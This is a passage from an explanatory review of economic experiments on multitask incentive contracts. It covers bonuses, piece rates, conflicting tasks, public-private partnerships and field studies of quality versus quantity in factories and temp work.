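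Suppose a principal offers a fixed wage of 150 and the agent works at full effort on both tasks. Before any bonus, the principal has 850 tokens and the agent has nothing left after his costs. A fair-minded principal pays him a bonus of 425, which makes them equal, and a selfish one pays nothing. With a 40 per cent chance of meeting a fair-minded principal, the agent can expect 170 tokens. If he takes the wage and does the minimum, he keeps 140. So even an agent who cares only about money does best by working at full effort on both tasks if more than about a third of principals are fair-minded.

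The same share of fair-minded people isn't enough to make the piece rate work. To persuade a fair-minded agent to put full effort into both tasks, the principal would have to pay him a fixed wage of 575 tokens in advance, which would leave each of them with 425. A selfish agent would take the wage and ignore task 2. A principal who trusts the agent therefore risks 575 tokens, whereas an agent who trusts the principal risks the 150 tokens his effort costs. Fehr and Schmidt conclude that the party for whom cooperation costs less should move first.

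Their account implies, oddly, that the selfish agents worked hardest and the fair-minded ones shirked. A fair-minded agent who works hard for nothing while the principal keeps 850 suffers from the inequality as well as the lost effort, so he avoids the risk by doing little. Fehr and Schmidt could not check this prediction because they had no separate measure of each participant's fairness.

The theory fits the numbers only roughly. In 106 of the 261 bonus contracts, the agent chose efforts that belong to neither of the two large groups, and a model with two types of agent does little to explain them. If 60 per cent of principals were selfish, many more than the observed quarter of hard-working agents should have gone without a bonus. Fehr and Schmidt claim only that the theory matches the broad pattern, and they accept that several rival theories of fairness would match it too. The experiment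 is good evidence that concern for fairness can support balanced effort, but much weaker evidence for their formula.

### Visible effort and hidden effort

The explanation depends on the principal seeing e₂, because she cannot reward balanced work that she does not know about. The unpaid task is like the home contractor's courtesy, which the homeowner can see but a contract cannot cover. Fehr and Schmidt's results do not show what happens when the principal cannot see the work.

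Hoppe and Schmitz did hide effort from the principal in their single-task experiment. Participants who could not communicate typically avoided gift exchange, in which one side is generous and hopes the other will return the favour. The comparison is loose because the two games differ in other ways, but it suggests that voluntary bonuses work in large part because the principal can see effort.

The agent may also need to know what its effort is worth to the principal. In *Rewards and Performance*, an experiment on routine and creative work, an unconditional wage gift improved performance on the routine task but not on the creative one. Participants did reciprocate on the creative task once they learned how valuable their ideas were and could control whether the principal received the benefit. Fehr and Schmidt's agents knew from the start exactly how many tokens each unit of effort would bring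 the principal. A teacher who doesn't know what the school authority gains from her pupils' curiosity may be less inclined to reciprocate a generous salary by fostering it.

### Whether the unpaid task loses effort

In Holmstrom and Milgrom's theory, a piece rate can reduce effort on the unmeasured task below its level under a fixed wage. Fehr and Schmidt's experiment does not test this. Principals could have offered only a fixed wage by setting the piece rate to zero, but none did. Even under a fixed wage, a selfish agent would have chosen e₂ = 1, because he gets no satisfaction from work in this game and so has no effort on task 2 for a piece rate to displace. The experiment instead found that e₂ was lower under piece rates than under a contract that rewarded both tasks.

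Brüggen and Moers (2007), in *The role of financial incentives and social incentives in multi-task settings*, compared a fixed wage with a financial incentive that favoured the measured task, each with and without social incentives in line with the principal's interest. Participants with the financial incentive put in significantly more total effort than those on a fixed wage, but divided it between tasks in a way that suited the principal significantly less well.

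Participants who were paid for only the measured task put in an amount of effort on the unmeasured task that was not significantly different from that of participants on a fixed wage. Their division of effort became worse because they did more of the measured task, without doing noticeably less of the other. Suppose an agent moves from 4 units of effort on each task to 8 on the measured task and 4 on the unmeasured one. His effort is less evenly divided, but the principal still gets all the work she was getting before and may well be better off. This is a much milder problem than if his effort on the unmeasured task had fallen to 2.

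Effort on the unmeasured task may still have fallen by an amount too small to detect. The finding is also compatible with the theory, which predicts that an incentive for one task will reduce effort on the other only if working on one makes the other more burdensome. And if people on a fixed wage do little of the unmeasured task, an incentive for the measured task can't reduce it by much.

Social incentives significantly reduced the distortion caused by the financial incentive. Brüggen and Moers conclude that social incentives make financial incentives more effective, because the principal keeps the extra effort and loses less from its being poorly divided between the tasks. Participants in Fehr and Schmidt's experiment also responded to something outside any enforceable contract, although there the motive worked mainly through the principal's willingness to pay.

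People may neglect unpaid tasks less when they do them alongside paid ones than when they do them afterwards, according to earlier research discussed in *Incomplete Incentives, Task Temporality, and Effort Spillover in a Multitask Environment*, a University of Waterloo thesis. The thesis itself examines whether success at a paid task can improve people's mood and so lead them to work harder at an unpaid task that follows.

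### When the measure gives tasks the wrong weights

Many real measures reward every task to some extent, but in the wrong proportions. *Incentive Alignment and Effort Provision in Multitask Contracts* (Nuño-Ledesma, 2025) studied measures that departed mildly or severely from what the principal valued. It tested each measure with two piece rates, one of the theoretically correct strength and one of the wrong strength. The figures below come from a preliminary conference draft, *Incentive Alignment and Reward Strength in Pay-for-Performance Contracts* (Nuño-Ledesma, 2020), which also describes the design.

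The 88 participants, students at a large American university, all played agents. A computer played the principal, so they had no human partner to please, repay or distrust. Half faced mild misalignment, in which measured performance was 3A + 4B and the quality the principal valued was 9.7A + 27B, where A and B are the efforts on the two tasks. The other half faced severe misalignment, with performance of 10A + 2B and quality of 8A + 58B. Random noise affected all four quantities. In terms of Baker's arrows, the angle between measure and value was about 17 degrees in the mild case and 71 in the severe one.

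In theory, the best piece rate is 5.47 for the mild case and 1.88 for the severe one. Every participant played 16 rounds at the best rate for their own group and 16 at the best rate for the other group. An agent who maximises his own payoff sets his effort on each task equal to the piece rate times that task's weight in the measure. For task A in the mild case, that is 5.47 × 3 = 16.4.

| Misalignment | Piece rate | Predicted effort (A, B) | Mean observed effort (A, B) |
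|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 5.47, as recommended | 16.4, 21.9 | 17.3, 20.7 |
| Mild | 1.88, too weak | 5.7, 7.5 | 8.5, 10.0 |
| Severe | 1.88, as recommended | 18.8, 3.8 | 19.2, 5.4 |
| Severe | 5.47, too strong | 54.7, 10.9 | 50.2, 13.3 |

Participants followed the measure closely. In the severe case, a unit of B added 58 points of quality and a unit of A only 8, yet at the recommended rate they put about three and a half times as much effort into A. The weights in the measure are enough to produce this distortion without effort substitution, since work on one task does not make the other more costly.

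Setting the wrong piece rate reduced the principal's profit by less than the theory predicts, especially when misalignment was mild. In that case, the theory predicts that the weak piece rate would lower her profit by 161 points a round. Nuño-Ledesma estimates that it lowered her profit by 89 points, or about a quarter. The agents' earnings did not fall detectably. With severe misalignment, the predicted loss from the strong piece rate was 650 points and the estimated loss was about 430, enough to turn an average profit into a loss. The published abstract reports the same pattern.

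Nuño-Ledesma suggests that weak incentives may be common outside the laboratory partly because an employer who sets the piece rate too low loses relatively little if the measure is reasonably good. But a computer assigned the contracts in his experiment. The experiment therefore measures how much is lost under a weak contract, not whether employers choose weak contracts for this reason.

At the recommended rate in the severe case, participants put 44 per cent more effort into task B than the theory predicts, although no human principal benefited. Error, or reluctance to drop a task almost entirely, can evidently produce some effort on badly rewarded work. This may partly explain why Fehr and Schmidt's piece-rate agents averaged 2.75 on task 2, which looks like a sign of fairness. Their lowest possible choice was 1, so mistakes could only raise the average.

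### Chosen numbers and real work

In Fehr and Schmidt's experiment, as in Nuño-Ledesma's, "effort" is a number that the participant picks and pays for in tokens or points. This lets the researcher calculate what a selfish agent would do and measure how far people depart from it. The researcher also decides in advance how the tasks interact. Fehr and Schmidt built effort substitution into their cost table, so their results cannot show that it occurs in a school or a factory. Picking a high number also doesn't tire or bore participants, or give them the satisfaction in work that makes a fixed wage effective in Holmstrom and Milgrom's model.

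Murad, Stavropoulou and Cookson (2019), in *Incentives and gender in a multi-task setting*, used real tasks for this reason. They gave 210 participants at a British university ten minutes to divide between moving sliders to the correct position on a screen and counting the zeros in tables of numbers. Participants earned 10 pence for each table they counted correctly. They earned a flat £3 for the first ten sliders and nothing for any more, and anyone who completed fewer than ten lost all pay for this part of the experiment.

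Under this scheme participants completed 18 sliders on average. They could do many more, since they had averaged about 43 in an earlier five-minute round that paid for each one. Murad and colleagues point out that even the eight sliders beyond the minimum were probably a precaution, because the screen did not show how many were correct.

Other groups had an extra reason to work on the sliders. A £5 prize for the three best performers in the session raised the average to 51 sliders. A donation of 10 pence to a charity of the participant's choice for each slider beyond the tenth raised it to 35, and adding a public certificate for the top three donors brought it to 37. Men in the prize group completed 29 tables, compared with 55 in the group without extra incentives, and women completed 38, compared with 50. People moved effort towards the task with the extra reward, and many gave up some of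 their own earnings to benefit a charity.

Averages hide large differences between people here too. With the prize, men completed about 63 sliders and women about 39, but with the donation there was no clear difference between them. An employer who tested an incentive on one group of workers could misjudge how strongly it would distort another group's work.

Experiments with real tasks still have some artificial features. The ten-minute limit made the tasks compete, much as Fehr and Schmidt's cost table did, because time spent on the sliders left less for the tables. The participants were again students playing for small sums. In Fehr and Schmidt's game, a pair could share at most €8.50 in a round.

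The brief, anonymous encounters probably make voluntary bonuses look less reliable than they are in a long employment relationship. Participants also knew that researchers were recording every choice, which may have had the opposite effect by making them more conscientious than they would be unobserved. Hong and colleagues reduced this second problem by secretly inspecting the quality of goods that factory workers made in their ordinary jobs.

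## Laboratory experiments on tasks that undermine each other

*Conflicting Tasks and Moral Hazard* reports an experiment by Hoppe and Kusterer in which promoting one of a merchant's two products makes the other less likely to sell. The tasks conflict only through their results. Unlike in Fehr and Schmidt's game, they do not compete for the agent's effort, and the contract is not limited to one of them.

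The idea that tasks can undermine each other comes from the study of courts. In *Advocates* (1999), Dewatripont and Tirole showed that conflict between tasks can explain why a legal system gives them to different people. If one investigator looks for evidence of both guilt and innocence, the two sets of findings may cancel out and leave the case as if he had found nothing. A prosecutor and a defence lawyer do not have this problem. Bolton and Dewatripont built a model of pay on this idea in their textbook *Contract Theory* (2005), and Hoppe and Kusterer extended it. Kusterer's dissertation, *Incentive provision with multiple tasks and multiple agents* (2014), contains their full model and results.

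### One seller with two products

Hoppe and Kusterer set each product's base chance of selling, α, at 0.4. Promoting a product raises that chance by ρ = 0.5, and promoting the other product lowers it by γ = 0.3. Each sale brings the merchant €15, and each promotion costs the seller €2.

| Products promoted | Neither sells | Exactly one sells | Both sell | Expected revenue | Revenue minus promotion costs |
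|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36% | 48% | 16% | €12 | €12 |
| One | 9% | 82% | 9% | €15 | €13 |
| Both | 16% | 48% | 36% | €18 | €14 |

The merchant and the seller together do best if the seller promotes both products. But the merchant can't see whether he does, so she can pay him only for sales. She also can't fine him for failing, because he has no money of his own.

The merchant's cheapest way to get both products promoted is to pay the seller a wage w only when both sell. The seller expects 0.36w − 4 if he promotes both and 0.16w if he promotes neither. These amounts are equal when 0.20w = 4, so w has to be €20. The merchant pays this wage 36 per cent of the time, which costs her €7.20 on average and leaves a profit of €10.80. Paying for single sales as well would not help, because exactly one product sells 48 per cent of the time whether he promotes both or neither.

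The seller's promotions cost him €4, so he keeps €3.20 of the €7.20, a surplus that economists call a *rent*. The merchant has to leave him this rent because the seller could earn the same €3.20 on average by doing nothing and hoping that both products sell anyway.

If the merchant wants only product 1 promoted, she should pay when product 1 sells and product 2 does not, because a sale of product 2 suggests that the seller has not promoted product 1. Promotion raises the chance of the result she pays for from 24 to 81 per cent, so the wage has to satisfy 0.57w = 2, which gives €3.51. The expected wage is €2.84 and her profit is about €12.16. In theory, then, a merchant with one seller should pay for only one promotion, although this earns her only 16 cents more than paying nothing and getting no promotion.

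The seller's lack of money matters here as much as the conflict between the tasks. Schmitz (2012), in *Job Design with Conflicting Tasks Reconsidered*, points out that in a closely related model, an agent with money could pay the principal in advance and keep all the revenue. With Hoppe and Kusterer's numbers, a seller could pay up to €14 for the right to sell both products. He would then promote both, because that leaves him the most revenue after costs.

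### Two sellers with one product each

If the merchant has two sellers, each able to promote one product, she does best to pay each seller only when his own product sells and the other seller's does not.

If both promote, this happens to each seller 24 per cent of the time (0.6 × 0.4). If one of them stops, his product's chance of selling falls to 10 per cent and his colleague's rises to 90, so he is paid only 1 per cent of the time (0.1 × 0.1). The wage must therefore satisfy 0.23w = 2, which gives €8.70. On average, the merchant pays the two sellers €4.17 in total, which leaves her a profit of €13.83 and each seller a rent of only 9 cents.

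The conflict between the tasks helps the merchant in this case. If a lone seller shirks on both products, each has a 40 per cent chance of selling, but a seller who shirks while a colleague works hard almost never gets paid.

Without conflict (γ = 0), the merchant does better with one seller. A lone seller will promote both products for a wage of €6.15 when both sell, and the merchant's profit is €22.02. With two sellers her profit is €19.80, because she must leave each of them a rent, whereas one bonus can motivate a single seller to make both promotions. If Hoppe and Kusterer's other numbers stay fixed, two sellers become the better choice once γ exceeds about 0.07.

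### What the participants did

Hoppe and Kusterer ran four treatments with 474 students at the University of Cologne, varying the number of sellers (one or two) and the value of γ (0.3 or zero). Merchants offered a wage for each possible combination of sales, except that a seller earned nothing when neither product sold. Sellers saw the offers, including any offer to a colleague, and decided whether to promote. Everyone played a single anonymous round, so nobody could build a reputation or learn from experience.

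| | One seller, conflict | Two sellers, conflict | One seller, no conflict | Two sellers, no conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of merchants | 60 | 40 | 57 | 40 |
| Neither product promoted | 23.3% | 2.5% | 5.3% | 5.0% |
| One product promoted | 40.0% | 22.5% | 7.0% | 25.0% |
| Both products promoted | 36.7% | 75.0% | 87.7% | 70.0% |
| Merchant's predicted profit | €12.16 | €13.83 | €22.02 | €19.80 |
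| Merchant's average profit | €7.50 | €7.20 | €14.30 | €10.70 |
| Average wages paid | €7.20 | €8.60 | €11.80 | €12.90 |

Lone sellers who faced the conflict promoted both products in 36.7 per cent of cases. In the other three treatments the share was at least 70 per cent, and all three differences are statistically significant.

Missing measurement cannot explain this reluctance, because merchants in every treatment saw both sales and could pay for both. Effort substitution can't explain it either, since each promotion cost €2 whatever else the seller did. Hidden effort does matter, because a merchant who could pay for the promotions directly, rather than for sales, would have bought both. But effort was hidden in all four treatments, so this by itself cannot explain differences between them.

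When the products conflicted, dividing the promotions between two sellers was enough to double the share of cases in which both took place. This comparison is the most informative because the probabilities and costs were identical with one seller and with two. Comparing a lone seller with and without conflict is less informative, because conflict also reduces what the second promotion adds to revenue minus costs, from €5.50 to €1. A lone seller might skip it simply because it achieves little.

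### Why a third of lone sellers still promoted both

Merchants offered far more than the theory predicts, but the form of their offers gave a selfish seller little reason to work. Most offered at least €4 for any sale, enough to cover the cost of promoting both products, and kept at least half of the surplus. Keeping half limited the wage for two sales to €17, less than the €20 needed to make two promotions worthwhile.

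An offer of €6 for one sale and €13.40 for two is close to the average. Under this offer, a seller who promotes nothing expects to earn €5.02, because he is often paid for sales that would have happened anyway. Promoting one product lowers his expected earnings to €4.13, and promoting both lowers them to €3.70.

Under conflict, 46 merchants with one seller made offers that followed this pattern of fairness and treated the two products alike. In 45 of those cases, the seller would have earned most on average by promoting nothing. Only six sellers did so, while 21 promoted one product and 18 promoted both. Kusterer attributes this mainly to reciprocity, which may also have led some of Fehr and Schmidt's agents to work on an unpaid task. With the offer in the example, promoting both products costs the seller €1.32 on average and gains the merchant €3.32, so it is a fairly cheap way to return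 a favour.

The sellers also paid attention to the structure of the offer. Those who promoted both products had been offered a wage that was on average €8.74 higher for two sales than for one, compared with €6.60 higher for those who promoted only one product. Some sellers may have misjudged the odds and thought that a large bonus for two sales made promoting both products worthwhile. They played only one round, so they had no chance to correct such a mistake.

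Sellers with a colleague were also willing to promote against their own financial interest. Under conflict, 26 of them received offers that made not promoting more profitable whatever the colleague did, and 23 promoted anyway. Lone sellers were almost as willing to make one promotion, since 39 of the 45 promoted at least one product. But many of them did not make the second promotion, which would have undercut the first.

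#### Why two sellers did not earn the merchant more

Theory predicts that a merchant facing the conflict earns €1.67 more with two sellers than with one. In the experiment, merchants earned €0.30 less with two, although the difference is not statistically significant. Kusterer's explanation is that lone sellers promoted both products more often than predicted, and that merchants gave away more of the surplus when they had two people to treat fairly. Merchants tended to keep at least half with one seller but to give away considerably more than half with two.

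Luck may also have affected the results. Given the promotions that sellers chose, revenue should have averaged about €17.20 with two sellers, but profits and wages together came to €15.80. With one seller, the total was €14.70 rather than the expected €15.40, a smaller shortfall. The experiment is therefore strong evidence that two sellers promote conflicting products more often, but it doesn't establish which arrangement is more profitable.

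Offering generous wages was expensive for the merchants. A merchant who offered no wages could have expected to earn €12 from products that sold without promotion, more than merchants earned on average in three of the four treatments.

Hoppe and Kusterer decided how many sellers each merchant had. Kusterer suggests that sellers might react differently if the merchant made this choice herself, because a seller could see the hiring of a rival as unfriendly and work less.

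### Cost savings that lower quality

Test practice that bores pupils raises their measured scores but damages their curiosity, which is not measured. *Public-Private Partnerships versus Traditional Procurement* (Hoppe, Kusterer and Schmitz, 2013) reports an experiment that comes close to this combination of conflicting tasks and a missing measure. The experiment tests a model by Oliver Hart in which a government wants someone to build and then operate a facility, such as a school or hospital.

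The builder can make two investments, each of which costs 4 and reduces later operating costs by 12. One also raises the quality of the service by 12, while the other lowers it by 12. All values are in the experiment's own currency. The government can observe the investments, but no contract can depend on them or on quality.

| Investments made | Operating costs | Government's benefit | Benefit minus all costs |
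|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 24 | 48 | 24 |
| Quality-raising only | 12 | 60 | 44 |
| Quality-lowering only | 12 | 36 | 20 |
| Both | 0 | 48 | 40 |

In a *public-private partnership*, one contractor both builds and operates the facility for a fixed price. Each investment costs him 4 and saves him 12, so he should make both, even though one harms the service. Under *traditional procurement*, the government hires a builder and an operator separately. The builder gains nothing from lower operating costs, so he should make neither investment. In theory, the partnership is therefore better here, with a surplus of 40 against 24. If the harmful investment lowered quality by more than 28 instead of 12, separate contractors would be better.

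Of the 400 participants, 176 took part in these two treatments. They played 20 rounds in fixed groups, with three candidates competing on price for each job. Contractors who both built and operated made the harmful investment in 95 per cent of cases, compared with 2.5 per cent for separate builders. The combined contractors made the beneficial investment in 98.8 per cent of cases, compared with 49.1 per cent for separate builders. The average surplus was 39.95 under the partnership and 33.71 with separate contractors.

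These results are almost the reverse of those for the lone seller, who earned money from both products and was reluctant to promote one at the other's expense. The contractor earned nothing from quality, so he had no reason to avoid damaging it. A conflict between two results can produce too little effort when both are paid, and too much harmful effort when only one is. The experiment does not show how much harm paying for quality would have prevented, because none of its treatments allowed a contract that paid for quality.

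Separate builders made the beneficial investment far more often than a selfish builder would. Governments often passed over the cheapest builder, and when they did, the chosen builder made only the beneficial investment in 66 per cent of cases. But builders seem to have made this investment to protect their chances of future work. Just one of the 16 made it in the last round, when there was no more work to win.

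#### Who bears the operating costs

The other 224 participants played two versions with subcontracting. In one, the government hired a builder, who then hired and paid an operator. These builders made the harmful investment in 75.6 per cent of cases. In the other, the government hired an operator, who then paid a builder a fixed price, and builders made the harmful investment in 14.4 per cent of cases. Both versions had a separate builder and operator, so separating the work protected quality only if the builder did not bear the operating costs.

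Builders sometimes made the harmful investment even under a fixed price. When operators passed over the cheapest builder, the chosen builder made both investments in 35.6 per cent of cases, although neither brought him any profit. He was apparently returning a favour to the operator who had hired him. The operator saved 24 in costs, but the government gained nothing, because the harmful investment cancelled the improvement in quality from the beneficial one. Reciprocity therefore helps a principal only if the agent directs it towards her.

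In two theoretical papers, the best division of work depends on more than the conflict between tasks. *On Multitasking and Job Design in Relational Contracts* (Ishihara, 2016) studies long relationships in which a single distorted measure covers several tasks. Giving the tasks to different agents reduces the misallocation of effort but makes informal promises harder to sustain, so it is best only if the parties care enough about the future. In Kragl and Schöttner's *Wage Floors, Imperfect Performance Measures, and Optimal Job Design*, specialists are more efficient, but a high enough minimum wage leads the principal to dismiss one of them or even drop some tasks.

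### When one task follows the other

Hoppe and Kusterer's sellers promote both products at the same time. Schmitz shows that if the tasks come one after the other, assigning both to one agent can be better than separating them. This result is for agents who, like the sellers, have no money of their own.

Suppose a contractor designs a building and then constructs it. Without effort, each stage succeeds with probability 0.2. Effort on the design raises its chance of success to 0.7. Effort on construction adds 0.5 to its chance of success if the design stage failed, which leaves the contractor with a conventional plan, but only 0.25 if the design stage succeeded, because the resulting innovative plan is harder to build. Effort costs 10 at each stage.

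To motivate construction, the principal has to offer a bonus of 20 after a failed design (0.5 × 20 = 10) and 40 after a successful one (0.25 × 40 = 10). Although a successful design makes construction harder, it also doubles the contractor's expected rent from construction, from 0.7 × 20 − 10 = 4 after a failed design to 0.45 × 40 − 10 = 8 after a successful one.

If the same contractor does both the design and the construction, a successful design brings him an extra 4 in the construction stage, so a design bonus of 16 is enough. A separate designer does not get this extra 4 and needs a bonus of 20. Since the design succeeds with probability 0.7, using one contractor for both jobs saves the principal 2.80 on average, so she pays 28 instead of 30.80.

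The effect reverses if success in the first stage makes effort in the second more effective. A contractor who does both stages then earns a smaller rent in the second after a success than after a failure, which gives them a reason to shirk in the first. The principal should therefore hire a different person for each stage.

Schmitz's reversal depends on how the first task harms the second. In the example, a successful design makes construction harder, however much effort the designer put in. In a later version of the paper, Schmitz adds that two agents are again the better choice if the harm comes from the designer's effort, whether or not the design succeeds. Effort also causes the conflict between Hoppe and Kusterer's products, because promoting one lowers the other's chance of selling even if the promoted product doesn't sell.

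The result also changes if an early success hurts the second stage without making effort there less effective. In *Job design with sequential tasks and outcome externalities revisited*, Pi (2014) finds that if a first-stage success raises the fixed cost of the second stage, but not by too much, the principal should again give conflicting tasks to two agents. In *Another Look at Job Design with Conflicting Tasks*, Pi (2018) also reaches different conclusions from Schmitz's when an early success changes the part of the second task's chance of success that does not depend on effort. A principal therefore needs to know how two tasks conflict before deciding whether to separate them.

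## Field evidence from factories, schools and other workplaces

To test whether a reward harms unmeasured work in a real job, a researcher has to measure that work. But an employer can usually obtain any good record of quality that a researcher can. Al-Ubaydli, Andersen and colleagues (2012), in *Carrots that Look Like Sticks*, point out that the employer could then tie pay to quality, which would remove the problem the researcher wanted to study. Even if the employer doesn't, workers who know that their employer sees the records may take care anyway.

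### A secret check on quality in five Chinese factories

Hong and colleagues avoided this difficulty by inspecting quality without telling the workers. Between April 2009 and July 2012 they ran nine sessions at five firms in Fujian province. The 126 workers packed clocks and GPS accessories, assembled alarm devices or made parts for clocks. Managers recorded how much each worker produced, but they checked at most 5 per cent of the goods and did not record who had made them, so workers risked little by being careless.

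The researchers' inspectors examined every unit, either in a separate room or when the workers were off duty, and counted each worker's mistakes for each hour, which gave 2,272 observations. The workers did not know about the inspections or that they were part of an experiment.

Each session began with three to eight hours of ordinary work as a baseline. Half the workers then received a letter offering a bonus for high output, usually for one working day. The others received a letter that only thanked them for their hard work. In the next round the two groups swapped. In one session, where workers wedged components into clock modules, the bonus was 0.2 yuan for every unit above 700 an hour. They had averaged 597 an hour during the baseline, and a worker who reached 750 earned an extra 10 yuan for that hour. The bonuses were about 40 per cent of base pay.

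Three of the firms normally paid a flat hourly wage and the other two paid piece rates. The table compares the bonus rounds with the control rounds, in which workers received only thanks.

| | All workers | Flat hourly wage | Piece rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of workers | 126 | 64 | 62 |
| Estimated rise in output | 16.2% | 29.0% | 3.7% |
| Estimated rise in defect rate | 72.4% | 97.0% | Not significant |
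| Mean defect rate, baseline | 0.88% | 1.90% | 0.132% |
| Mean defect rate, control | 1.23% | 2.37% | 0.123% |
| Mean defect rate, bonus | 1.63% | 3.16% | 0.125% |
| Hours reaching the bonus target, control | 36.9% | 51.1% | 23.2% |
| Hours reaching the bonus target, bonus | 58.5% | 87.1% | 30.5% |

These figures come from the 2015 working paper. The 2013 version by Hong and colleagues reports increases of 25.6 per cent in output and 61.3 per cent in defects, because it compares the bonus with the baseline instead of the control. In their 2018 article, Hong and colleagues again find that workers gave up quality for quantity, and that the effect is statistically significant only for those on a flat wage.

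#### How much quality the firms lost

The defect rate is the number of mistakes a worker made divided by the number she could have made. A worker at the alarm factory, for example, could make a mistake when plugging a circuit into a shell, attaching a label, brushing parts, folding the instructions or packing the box. Workers made about 12 mistakes per 1,000 opportunities in the control rounds and about 16 under the bonus. That is an increase of about a third, much less than 72.4 per cent, and the difference is not quite statistically significant at the usual 5 per cent level (p = 0.06).

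The larger figure comes from a regression on the logarithm of the defect rate, which compares each worker with herself. About a quarter of the hourly observations contained no mistakes, and zero has no logarithm, so Hong and colleagues added one ten-millionth to every rate. A change from no mistakes to a defect rate of 1 per cent then adds 11.5 to the logarithm, while a change from 1 to 2 per cent adds only 0.7. If six hours in every hundred went from no mistakes to a rate of 1 per cent, the average logarithm would rise by about 0.7, the size of the reported effect. The 72.4 per cent is therefore better evidence that quality fell than of how far it fell. Hong and colleagues report that the size of the added number does not affect their conclusions, and that the plain defect rate gives qualitatively the same results.

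Workers on a flat wage made about 24 mistakes per 1,000 opportunities in the control rounds and 32 under the bonus, again an increase of a third. Their output rose by 29 per cent, and Hong and colleagues find that it still rose after they subtracted the defects. Whether a firm would gain from such a bonus depends on what it pays for the extra output and what a defect costs. A wrongly fitted circuit in a burglar alarm could cost far more than a badly folded instruction sheet.

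The letter of thanks provides some evidence on why quality fell under the bonus. The letter raised output by 9.4 per cent over the baseline, with no accompanying rise in the defect rate in the regression. Hong and colleagues conclude that the production process does not force workers to make more mistakes when they speed up. On this view, quality fell under the bonus because workers shifted effort from quality to quantity. The simple averages give this weaker support, since the mean defect rate also rose between the baseline and the control rounds, from 0.88 to 1.23 per cent. The two measures can differ because a few hours with very high defect rates raise the average rate far more than they raise the average logarithm of the rate.

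#### Workers who already earned piece rates

Hong and colleagues suggest that workers on piece rates were already producing close to their limit, so the bonus could not raise their output much. In their model, the burden of extra effort rises faster when effort is already high, so the same bonus leads a worker who is already going fast to add less output and give up less quality.

Another possible explanation is the design of the bonus. A worker earned nothing extra until she passed the hourly target, and workers on piece rates passed it in fewer than a third of the bonus hours. A worker who expected to finish at 600 units earned no bonus by making 620. For much of the time, the bonus may have given these workers no reason to work differently, so it was a weak test of whether they would sacrifice quality.

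The firms, not the researchers, had also decided who worked for a flat wage and who for piece rates, and the two groups did different work. All the piece-rate workers made clock parts, typically 500 to 600 an hour, while the flat-wage workers packed or assembled between 24 and 122 units an hour. Some of the difference in results may come from the jobs. The estimate for piece-rate workers is also imprecise. Their defects rose by about 49 per cent on the logarithmic scale, but this estimate is too uncertain to distinguish from zero, and their average defect rate hardly changed.

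The model implies that workers on a piece rate already put less effort into quality than they would on a flat wage. Even if the bonus did no harm to these workers' quality, that may be because the piece rate had already reduced it, so paying a piece rate would not be a way to protect quality. The experiment can't test this because no group of workers did the same job under both kinds of base pay.

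### Visible defects in one of the same factories

Wanlida, a large electronics manufacturer, was among the firms paying a flat wage. Hossain and List (2009) had earlier run an experiment there with different tasks, described in *The Behavioralist Visits the Factory*. From July 2008 to January 2009, 165 workers took part, some in production teams and others as individual inspectors. At the end of each week, the firm reported the number of defective units for each team or individual.

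A typical bonus was 80 yuan for each week in which average hourly output reached a target. This was more than a fifth of even the best-paid worker's weekly salary. Some letters promised the money for reaching the target, and others granted it provisionally and took it away if output fell short. Both versions raised output, and the threat of a loss raised it by about 1 per cent more than the promise of a gain.

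Hong and colleagues report that this experiment found no sign of workers trading quality for quantity. These workers had fixed wages, like the group whose quality suffered most in the later study, so combining a fixed wage with an output bonus isn't enough to make workers neglect quality. The obvious difference is that management in this experiment could see the quality of the work and knew which team or individual was responsible.

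The studies differed in how workers were paid as well as in visibility. The weekly bonus was all or nothing, and managers wanted workers to reach the target in 60 to 80 per cent of cases. A team safely above the target had no reason to go faster, whereas Hong and colleagues paid for every additional unit. Workers on the weekly bonus may simply have had less incentive to cut corners.

### Temporary workers who made fewer mistakes

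Al-Ubaydli and colleagues found the opposite of the expected result among 66 workers they hired through a temp agency to prepare fundraising letters for two days. One group earned $9 an hour. The other earned $8 an hour plus 20 cents per envelope, or about $10.60 an hour at their average speed.

Workers had to match each letter with its address label and enclose the right materials. They also had to look up addresses in a long list and record them, so that the charity wouldn't write to the same household twice. Supervisors collected the envelopes every hour but the recording sheets only at the end of the day, which suggested that they would check the sheets less closely.

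| Average per worker | Flat wage | Piece rate |
|---|---|---|
| Envelopes per hour | 14 | 13 |
| Critical errors per envelope, such as a wrong address | 0.034 | 0.003 |
| Other packing errors per envelope | 0.47 | 0.35 |
| Recording errors per envelope | 0.49 | 0.20 |

The fall in recording errors is the most convincing of these differences. It is large and statistically significant, and it concerns a slow task that workers could have skipped to pack more envelopes. The tenfold difference in critical errors is less reliable because these errors were rare and very unevenly distributed among workers. Flat-wage workers also averaged only 0.005 critical errors per envelope in a related experiment that included two of the same flat-wage sessions.

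The piece rate did not raise output either, so these workers were not trading accuracy for speed. The experiment shows that a piece rate need not harm the parts of a job it doesn't reward, but it doesn't show that workers who speed up in response will maintain their quality.

#### A piece rate as a sign of close monitoring

Al-Ubaydli and colleagues attribute this to the workers not knowing how closely their new employer would check their work. An employer has to count output to pay a piece rate. A worker offered one may reason that an employer who counts envelopes is probably good at finding mistakes too. If so, the offer itself makes the worker more careful.

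They tested this reasoning in a laboratory with 180 students, who played as managers and workers for 40 rounds. A quarter of the managers were good monitors, who detected all poor quality, and workers automatically lost 30 points when caught. The other managers detected none and lost 40 points if they used a piece rate, which good monitors could use without losing points. Workers knew these odds but not which kind of manager they had. Workers chose a level of 1 or 2 for quantity and for quality.

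Under a piece rate, high quality cost a worker producing the high quantity 20 points. When a computer chose the pay scheme at random, the scheme gave workers no information about the manager. A worker who produced low quality then had a one-in-four chance of losing 30 points, an average loss of 7.5, so low quality was the better choice. When managers chose the scheme themselves, most of the good monitors offered piece rates, but only 1 per cent of the bad monitors did. A worker offered a piece rate could then expect an almost certain penalty for poor quality, so it was worth spending 20 points to avoid losing 30.

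The students behaved accordingly in the main version of the game. When the computer chose, quantity was higher under a piece rate than under a flat wage, but average quality was lower, at 1.2 compared with 1.4. This is the trade-off that Holmstrom and Milgrom's theory predicts. When managers chose, quantity was again higher under the piece rate, and so was average quality, at 1.8 compared with 1.3.

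This shows that people can draw the inference when the rules give them a reason to, but nobody measured what the envelope packers believed about their employer, so we don't know whether they drew it. The explanation also requires workers to be unsure about monitoring. Workers in the Fujian factories already knew about the sampling inspections, so a bonus offer would have told them little new.

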